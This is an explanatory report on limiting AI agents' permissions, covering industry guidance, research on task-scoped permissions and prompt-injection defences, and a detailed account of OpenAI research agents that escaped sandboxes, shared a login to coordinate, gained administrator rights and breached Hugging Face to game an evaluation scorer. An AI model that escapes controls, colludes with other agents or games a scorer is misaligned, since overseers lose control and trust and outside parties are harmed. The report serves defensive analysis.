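The shop could have the agent write drafts and let an employee send them. Suppose the shop receives 200 messages a day and each takes four minutes to answer by hand, for a total of about 13 hours. Checking each draft for 20 seconds would take about 67 minutes a day, so the shop would still save more than 90 percent of that time. But an employee who approves 200 drafts a day may soon stop reading them closely, as programmers did with permission prompts.

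Another solution is to split the work between two sessions. The first reads the customer's message and passes on only an order number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "late parcel". The second, a new session that never sees the message, looks up the order and replies. This is much safer, but it fails when a customer asks the shop to combine two orders and send them to her sister, because the list has no entry for that. Handling such requests was a reason to use a language model instead of a form.

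The rule is aimed at prompt injection and does little to prevent other failures. An agent that reads only trusted text may still be able to change a live database, so it could cause an accident like the one at PocketOS. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change things can be harmful even without access to private data. For example, an agent might follow a hidden instruction to vandalize a public website. These gaps are a good reason to treat the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which is how Meta presented it.

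### Official advice and flexible work

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, starting with least privilege. The principles are ordered by stage of an agent's life, from design to operation, not by importance. The list drew on leading developers, academic research and government frameworks, so the inclusion of least privilege shows how little disagreement there is about the principle.

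Governments give similar advice. In its January 2026 framework for agentic AI, Singapore's government tells organizations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to design systems that limit the damage a hijacked model can do.

Microsoft's July guidance is more specific. Each agent should have its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. Its roles should match small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and should separate reading from writing. When a task needs more, the agent should get just-in-time access. Microsoft also wants companies to look for what banks called toxic combinations. An agent with access to e-mail, files, tickets and code, for example, can combine information in ways nobody approved. (Microsoft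 sells identity management software, which makes this advice good for business, but it also sells agents and has no interest in making them useless.)

Critics could fairly object that this advice assumes someone can list the agent's tasks. A traditional program follows steps its developer chose, so the code can show which permissions it needs, but people use an agent because it can choose the steps itself. Oso acknowledges, even though it sells such restrictions, that some companies limit their agents so tightly that the agents become useless, while others never get their agents past testing.

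Limiting an agent's permissions is more practical when its work is repetitive. Suppose an invoice agent does 1,000 tasks a week, and 950 of them need the same ten permissions. If an employee takes two minutes to approve each of the other 50, approvals take 100 minutes a week, which is a small amount of time to spend protecting a company's bank account. If a general assistant does the same number of tasks but 400 of them need unusual permissions, approvals would take more than 13 hours a week, and many users would soon give the assistant full access.

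Microsoft's advice therefore suits an agent with a defined job in a company much better than it suits OpenClaw. For general assistants, broad read access with limits on deleting data, making payments and messaging strangers may be more realistic. These limits would have protected Yue's inbox, but they still leave private data at risk if the agent can send anything out, for example by visiting a web address that contains the data.

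Bengio and colleagues dispute that safety and usefulness simply trade off. They report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents. If so, a company that can show what its agent can't do may be willing to use it for more. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, whose regulators will ask for such evidence. The popularity of OpenClaw suggests that many individuals will use an agent without it.

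A company that accepts the advice has to keep following it after a pilot succeeds. Microsoft warns that the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give a new agent the rights of an owner or administrator to get a pilot working, and never return to reduce them. Once the pilot succeeds, the agent is doing useful work, and narrowing its access might break something. A company can avoid this by setting an expiry date when it grants the rights, so that they lapse unless someone renews them. The agent would then lose access if nobody acted, much as GitHub's read-only default protects the projects of developers who never open the settings.

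## Research agents inside AI companies

AI companies start using their own agents early, often running them on models that they have not released and may never release. The agents write software and run experiments on the same networks that hold the companies' most valuable secrets, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can use them to run the model. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and into another company's servers. OpenAI spent the next four months reducing what its agents could reach, and it has published more about that effort than most organizations publish about their access controls.

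### Access before and after staff use

A model's access at OpenAI changes greatly once staff begin working with it. During training and testing, the model's agents run in sandboxes on research computers. Before July, a sandbox typically included a command line and Python. OpenAI could add package installation or controlled web access depending on the task, and it ran some tasks with neither.

The model leaves the sandbox once employees use it for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement published on November 18, 2026, describes both stages. At the second stage, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to a Japanese news article about the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI described the move out of the sandbox as a major change in risk.

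OpenAI grants this access deliberately. Agents need to read code to repair it, and OpenAI also wants to see how a model behaves in ordinary work before selling it to the public. OpenAI keeps the same model off the internet in training and connects it when it has a job to do, which is good evidence that agents get broader access because it makes them more useful. It is weaker evidence that each agent needs everything on the list. For example, an agent fixing a failed test needs the source code but probably not the Slack messages.

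*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the restrictions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also frustrated users and often made long background sessions impossible. Some users switched to full access, which removed every limit that the system enforced. OpenAI's alternative, which resembles Claude Code's auto mode, has a second agent review any action that would cross the sandbox boundary.

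In an example from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. By April 2026 most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app ran in this mode. The 99 percent approval rate is as ambiguous as the approval rates for permission prompts. The number of actions that needed something outside the sandbox is more informative. They made up about 7 percent of the total, which is too many for a person to approve by hand but few enough for software to check one at a time.

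Agents also inherit the broad access of the employees who run them. OpenAI replayed tasks in which an internal model had previously misbehaved, with new monitoring in place, and described some minor actions that the monitor missed. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines that belonged to the same employee, for no good reason. It also tried colleagues' machines but couldn't get in, because the employee's permissions, though broader than the task required, didn't cover them.

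For assistants that run continuously, like OpenClaw, OpenAI uses sandboxes, automatic review and a separate identity for each agent. Anthropic has widened Claude's access inside the company.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble at OpenAI began when an agent had less access than its task required. On May 8, in a training run, the agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. An employee would have complained to someone, but the agent kept trying. One of the few things it could reach was an internal service that supplied software packages, and it tried and failed to get to the internet through that service.

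Within days, other agents with missing files were leaving each other notes on the package service. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By late May some agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen both the notes and the forbidden connections. In late June agents got administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation the agents were working on.

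The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new work, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

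The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

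METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most already had the correct answer through cheating, but kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

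METR's investigation mostly covered the week from July 7 to July 13 and left out the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI is the only source on that intrusion. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from cases it noted.

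OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, which matters for long projects, and to work with other agents. Both traits make agents useful, but they made this incident worse. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A restriction is more likely to hold if an agent has an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

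The risk that at least one agent will get around a restriction also grows with the number of agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way around some restriction. A company could reasonably ignore that risk for one agent. If it runs 20,000 agents and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If that agent can leave messages for the others, it can give the method to all of them.

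### An open connection at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases of its own. In each, a Claude model working with another company's test environment had reached the internet and entered an outside organization's real systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million found no other cases.

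Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models had not technically escaped a sandbox, because the connection was already open.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately given internet access for that test.

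| What the agents could reach | How they came to reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, with a shared login | OpenAI granted it so that agents could install software |
| The open internet from OpenAI's isolated tasks | Agents got around the controls |
| Parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's infrastructure | Agents broke in |
| The internet in Anthropic's four cases | Someone left it open by mistake |
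| The internet in the British test | The testers granted it |

These incidents are therefore weak evidence that companies grant dangerous access because it is useful. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decided that these agents would work better with internet access. Both companies did switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking, to measure its full ability, but that decision concerned the model's behavior, not its permissions.

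The package service is the exception. OpenAI explains that its controls balanced security against usefulness as it understood the threat at the time, and that some work needed packages or web pages. It could have narrowed access by installing a fixed set of packages in each sandbox beforehand, but a task that needed a package nobody had thought of would then have had too little access. It could more easily have given each task its own login. The shared login was simpler to run, but the work didn't require it.

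### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's first response went much further than its early July repairs. On July 20 it began blocking all outbound connections from its research sandboxes, and it later removed the package service from them. It also paused work in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

OpenAI then restored access in stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also reduced standing privileges. OpenAI's procedure was better designed than the NSA's after Snowden, which let removed rights gradually return. But the company has not said how many teams asked for internet access or how many it refused, which would be the best measure of how much the work depended on that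 access.

In August, some research could still use a controlled internet service, including to fetch live pages, with OpenAI's approval. That changed after September 20, when an agent working on a training task that involved search found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

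OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is an improvement over relying on each researcher's program to include an off switch. But it would have saved little time in September if most of the two and a half hours went on deciding whether to stop. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm. If the September alert was one of those, staff took several times as long as the 30 minutes allowed.

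Removing a permission from these agents is also less final than removing one from an employee. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new offline environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had separated. A list of an agent's permissions therefore doesn't show everything it can reach. OpenAI continues to run these tests.

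OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The first review includes tests of whether the model evades security restrictions and whether its reasoning is easy to monitor. OpenAI also replays records of employees' past work with Codex to see how the new model would have behaved. After the first review, the model still gets access to the internet, Slack, the source code and the infrastructure. OpenAI monitors every use, maintains filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and generally requires employees who use Codex to have the automatic reviewer on.

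So the restrictions apply mainly to training and testing. Some of the difference from staff use makes sense, because a model in training may not have completed its safety training, and thousands of its agents may act without anyone checking individual steps. (OpenAI's example of scale was a run of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.) A model in staff use has passed some tests, but it can damage far more. OpenAI says that at this stage it relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behavior and on catching mistakes.

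OpenAI has shown no sign so far of loosening its ban on live internet access in frontier training. It has lifted its pauses, which it always described as temporary. Two months is too short to judge whether the ban will last, and the pressure to relax it will be greatest when a competitor trains a better model with live search.

### Delays and computing power

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold. A significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to the more secure environment, with safety research given priority. The two-week pause and the suspension from September 20 to October 1 add up to about 25 days, though they did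 not cover exactly the same work.

Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors when models run, with large differences between types of work. That is a share of the monitored computing, not of everything the company runs, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* treats it as the overhead of the new system. If OpenAI monitored half of its computing, the overhead would be 10 percent of the total.

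July's break-in was one of two reasons for the isolation and delay. The other was that OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was approaching the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of any such model, whether or not the company planned to release it. Some of the isolation would therefore have been required even without the break-in, and the delay can't be divided between the two causes.

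The harm from doing nothing is harder to estimate, but two of OpenAI's findings suggest that less burdensome measures could have helped. In preliminary tests, Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July incident. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made both findings in hindsight, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. The staff who received one on June 27 let the evaluation continue.

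In August, Anthropic argued instead that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. A narrower remedy than a pause was reasonable for Anthropic's incidents because they came from a connection that someone could close, but it would not have been enough for agents that could find their own way out.

### Who can reach the weights

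The July incident also led OpenAI to restrict its own researchers. Only a few employees had ever used the main model involved, and by July 28 the company had shut it down, encrypted it and closed it to research (OpenAI, 2026). The company also moved the weights of the whole model family to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find from their original locations. It had reported that all work with that family stopped by July 23, but six days later it found another version still running, even though it knew exactly which weights to look for.

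Researchers lost a model, and versions derived from it, that they could have studied or built on. OpenAI has not quantified that loss. It was probably small compared with the weeks of paused training, because few people had used the model.

Secrecy among staff can also make their work harder. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun to compartmentalize its most sensitive projects. Employees working on one model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Some found it difficult to work this way, and one person described having access to either everything or nothing. JASON had made the same complaint about security clearances two decades earlier. OpenAI later began giving people access to particular parts of a project.

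Other staff thought OpenAI's access was too loose. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation in which five people described concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools, some from before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. The two reports could both be right, since a company can guard a few projects closely while leaving its ordinary code and documents open to most engineers, for much the same reasons as Google.

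Weights are easier to protect than documents because most people who work with a model need only its answers, not the weights themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorize access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour. Copying them out would take about 83 days, while a few megabytes of a researcher's questions and the model's answers would pass without delay.

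The same month, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the security standard that would apply to the model. The standard covers theft of the weights by outsiders, such as criminal groups, and by many insiders. The revision excluded employees who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic could still use controls against those employees, but it no longer had to show that the controls would stop them.

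With this exclusion, Anthropic openly acknowledged the administrator's problem. The people who keep a model running can usually find a way to copy it, so a promise to stop all of them would have been hard to keep. But running models is the main business of an AI company, so the exclusion may have covered a large share of its technical staff. An agent working through one of those employees' accounts would have inherited the same access. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the exclusion is best read as its position in 2025.

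## Experiments in fitting an agent's permissions to each task

Most of the agents in the preceding cases had access chosen for a person, a project or a whole class of work. Researchers are testing narrower, task-scoped permissions, which a system selects for one task and withdraws when the task ends. For example, an agent would hold two permissions while it summarizes open deals and two different ones while it pays an invoice.

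Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, is hopeful about fitting permissions to each task. Companies settled for access by role because changing a person's permissions for every task would have taken too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict within milliseconds which permissions the task needs. Noyan thinks an agent is easier to govern than an employee in this one respect.

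This would remove much of the work that was too much for the banks, whose managers faced millions of decisions about entitlements. But it depends on the text showing what the task will need, and the text would not have shown that for the administrator with the broken order server.

### Six hundred invented tasks

Noyan tested the idea on 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments, having already released the tasks and the system's design in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A language model generated the tasks and listed which of 15 permissions each one needed, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost completely with the model's. The permissions include reading a database, making web requests and e-mailing outsiders. Noyan gave the four most dangerous a weight of 3, eight others a weight of 2 and the remaining three a weight of 1, so an agent with all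 15 has a weighted total of 31.

The system combines a fixed limit for each department with a classifier that reads the task. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100.

The department limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the risk-weighted access that agents would have with all 15 permissions. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 percent. Most companies already have some limits, so it is more useful to compare the classifier's results with the limits alone. The classifier removed 78 percent of the risk-weighted access that remained under those limits.

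These percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100 percent. The classifier scored 84.2 percent without the department limits. The limits added 0.2 points by removing a required permission in each of two tasks. A perfect classifier would have scored at most about 86 percent, because the tasks need some access. Noyan's result is close to that, but the score doesn't show whether the agents could still do their work.

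Often they couldn't. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, which saw six worked examples and had no special training.

| Result on 100 test tasks | Noyan's classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks with a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Average risk weight of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

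Before running the experiment, Noyan committed to a standard for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 90 percent across the 15 types. Noyan tried six settings for each model, and none met both conditions. The strictest setting raised the small classifier's precision to 94 percent but left 27 percent of tasks without a permission they needed. Haiku's loosest setting reduced that share to 10 percent, but its precision fell to 70 percent.

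Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day and an employee takes two minutes to restore a missing permission. At an under-grant rate of 21 percent, restoring permissions takes seven hours of staff time a day. At 11 percent it takes less than four, but the agents get more access they don't need. A large company could staff either, though approval fatigue would be a risk at 210 requests a day. The rates are imprecise, since 21 failures in 100 tasks are consistent with a true rate of 14 to 30 percent. They could also be worse in a new department, because the training and test tasks came from the same six departments.

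The permission to read the database accounted for about a third of the remaining excess risk. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so no classifier can grant access to one kind without the other. Noyan concluded that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the classifier. The problem is much like that of the British tax official who mailed out a whole database because selecting a sample was harder.

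Noyan's system also includes fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. The rules changed nothing while the classifier was working. With the classifier switched off, they removed between 11.5 and 13.6 percent of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but they also blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. A system that blocked an agent only when it tried to use both would avoid nearly all of these failures, though Noyan hasn't tested one.

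### Agents with a choice of tools

Strict limits would matter less if agents chose less powerful tools on their own. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the agent has six tools that can each do the job, but three have more power than the job requires. For example, an agent that needs to record an employee's new manager can use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks. The simulation makes the ordinary tools fail at first with a temporary error to test how agents respond.

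Six of the 11 models used an over-powered tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios while there were still ordinary ones they hadn't tried. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. More capable models have appeared since, so the high rates are better evidence about the small models that many developers run cheaply than about the best ones available now.

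Agents often chose over-powered tools because earlier attempts had failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but did so after one failed attempt in 13 and after two in 35. OpenAI's research agents behaved similarly on a larger scale when their tasks depended on files they couldn't access.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce how often models chose a more powerful tool than they needed. One method cut an older Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-powered choices rose from 50 to 61 percent. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the less powerful of two permitted tools. Training aimed at that choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent with little loss of general ability.

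An easier remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10", and separately tried instructing the models to follow least privilege and retry failed tools. The control labels showed only the tool's response time. The results were clearest for the largest Qwen model they tested.

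| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Over-powered tool before trying every ordinary one | Over-powered tool at any point | Task finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

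The labels alone halved the rate in the first column, ToolPrivBench's main measure, but mostly by delaying the agent's choice of an over-powered tool. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Every ordinary tool in the test would have worked on a second try.

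A low rate of over-powered choices can also mean that an agent gives up easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 1.5 percent, but finished only 20 percent of its tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that it couldn't continue. This is safe, and in real work it might be the right response to three errors in a row, but it would leave most of the tasks to the user. The instruction raised the model's completion rate to 32 percent, probably because it included advice to retry.

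Labels also need to come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who could edit them could mark a dangerous tool as harmless. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits. Even with labels and instruction, the Qwen model used an over-powered tool in 39 percent of scenarios.

### How Progent changes the rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces limits with a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program blocks any call that isn't allowed by a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may use with it. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

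Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an e-mail from Alice.

1. The first rules allow only a search for that e-mail.
2. The e-mail turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes adding tools to read e-mail, look up the Slack account and post there. This expands the agent's access, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The language model then narrows the posting rule to that one name, and the change takes effect automatically.
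4. One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send e-mail, so Progent blocks the attempt.
5. The agent posts the summary.

Progent uses a logic solver to decide which changes need approval. This program can determine exactly whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If an attacker tricked the language model into proposing a dangerous expansion, the solver would still send it for approval.

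On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the success rate of planted attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On another test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Only 6 percent of the rule changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions. If that rate held for a coding session of 40 actions, the user would see two or three requests for approval, few enough to read each one.

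However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these main tests to imitate a careless user, so the approval step stopped nothing. The protection came from the language model, whose requests seldom included the tools that attackers wanted, and from the program that enforced the agent's rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded.

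*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that, in such a system, hostile text in a tool's results may lead the update process to relax the limits. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on that process, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Better attacks may exist, and a careless approver would let them through.

Agents seem to complete almost as many tasks when their permissions are fitted to each one. Shi and colleagues report that the share of ordinary tasks completed was unchanged or marginally lower, depending on the model. But when they froze the rules at the start, agents completed fewer tasks than when the rules could expand. The AgentDojo tests also left harmless read-only tools open throughout, so they mostly measured the effect of limiting what agents could change or send.

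Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Only 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5 percent succeeded with it. The benefit will probably be smaller still for current models, which are less likely to follow planted instructions, although Progent would also block some unauthorized actions that no attacker had prompted.

### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions

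*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from OAuth, the standard that lets a person connect one service to another without sharing a password, and doesn't rely on a language model to choose permissions. In OAuth, each service groups its operations into scopes, and the user approves whole scopes.

The agent first lists the operations it plans to use. MiniScope calculates which scopes would cover them and asks the user for any that she hasn't already granted. She can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope then gives the agent a temporary token and checks each operation against the scopes granted. It adds the user's real credentials only to operations that pass, so the agent never holds the credentials.

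To compare scopes, MiniScope gives each one a cost equal to the number of operations it allows. It then finds the choice that makes

total cost = cost of scope 1 + cost of scope 2 + …

as small as possible while covering every operation in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose a plan requires listing events and reading a calendar's settings. One scope covers the listing and allows 4 operations, another covers the settings and allows 5, and a third covers both and allows 7. The two narrow scopes add up to 9, so the third is better. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations each have more than one scope that can authorize them. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading commercial language models to choose the scopes, the models matched MiniScope's answer only 70 to 83 percent of the time.

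Counting operations treats reading an event's title and deleting a calendar as equally serious, though a developer can assign them different weights. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two sets can each be just sufficient for a task without either being narrower than the other. For example, an agent might be able to find a contract with access either to every file in one folder or to the titles of files in all folders. The wording of least privilege doesn't settle which is less dangerous, so someone has to decide.

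Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to services such as Gmail and Dropbox in 2025. Six requested more access than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was supposed to be read-only, but the scopes it requested covered 50 operations, including deleting messages, when 32 would have been enough. These connections do the same few things for every user, so the extra access wasn't needed to cover unforeseen work.

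MiniScope added only 1 to 6 percent to task time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on the kind of user. A user who always chooses "always allow" soon stops seeing confirmation prompts, but she has given the agent standing access again. *CreepScope* (2026) makes the general point that a system can authorize every call correctly and still leave an agent with access it no longer needs.

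Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops, so its security can't be compared directly with Progent's. In one example they give, a user asks the agent to answer an e-mail that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete. She refuses, and the task stops. The e-mail isn't deleted, but she still has to answer it because the permission request covered both the legitimate reply and the deletion.

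MiniScope's limits are also coarser than Progent's. Once the user allows the agent to send e-mail, MiniScope doesn't control who receives it. Zhu and colleagues kept it coarse because they expected users to tire of approving every recipient and file. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes OAuth in general for the same coarseness, since a scope for bank transfers doesn't specify the recipient or the amount. It proposes deriving permission for particular operations from the wording of the task. In the paper's own benchmark, this method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. That is encouraging, but the benchmark's tasks may have been unusually clear about what they required.

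### A budget for a GitHub agent

Parkinson and colleagues designed their "elastic" proposal for agents whose needs change while they work. Like JASON's tokens, it puts a price on access, but it charges for every minute an agent holds a permission. Their example is a user who works on two public GitHub repositories and owns 48 private ones.

The agent always has a small *baseline*, permission to read the public repositories' issues, which are reports and requests that anyone can post. It can request more, up to reading and writing code in all 50 repositories. Each extra permission is a *lease* that expires after at most 60 minutes for reading or 20 for writing. Each lease draws on a *budget* of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. A *ceiling* forbids some actions however much of the budget remains, including deleting a repository and combining all three properties in Meta's Rule of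 Two.

The user asks the agent to repair a failing build in one of the public repositories. Reading code has a basic price of 1 unit a minute and writing has a price of 3. A multiplier then raises the price as the agent approaches the ceiling:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the three forbidden properties already present).

The agent has been able to read public issues, which an attacker could have written, so one of the three properties is present and the multiplier is 1.5. Permission to change a public repository adds a second property and raises the multiplier to 3. The rate for read and write access together is then (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent requests write access separately, after read access, a surcharge for repeated requests raises the rate to 14.

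| How the agent gets access | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reads for 6 minutes, then adds writing for 6 minutes and releases both | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units |
| Requests both at the outset and keeps them for the full 20 minutes | 20 × 12 = 240 units |

The careful agent holds write access for 6 minutes and the other agent holds it for 20. Most of the saving comes from releasing access early. An agent that requested both permissions at the outset but released them after 12 minutes would incur 144 units. Early release saves 96 units, and reading before requesting write access saves another 51.

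Parkinson and colleagues chose the prices in this illustrative simulation to make the mechanism visible, and no AI agent made the simulated choices. Their separate experiment with privilege labels gives some reason to expect that agents would respond to prices, but it also suggests that many would still end up using powerful tools.

The same simulation includes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a public issue tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets access to eight before the budget can no longer support a ninth. Its owner then sees a single request for 22 more, which would look odd during a task to summarize issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling blocks publication throughout,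 even after that loss, because the code may still be in the agent's memory.

The budget therefore limited how much the agent could reach but didn't keep it from reading private code, which takes seconds. For secrets that nobody should see even once, Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

In earlier schemes for human workers, prices were meant to influence behavior partly because people who spent their budgets quickly could expect an audit. But an agent "has no fear of audit", as Parkinson and colleagues put it, so a separate program has to enforce its budget. Zhao and Johnson's scheme for bankers would have the same weakness if a company applied it to agents, because agents have no deferred bonus to lose.

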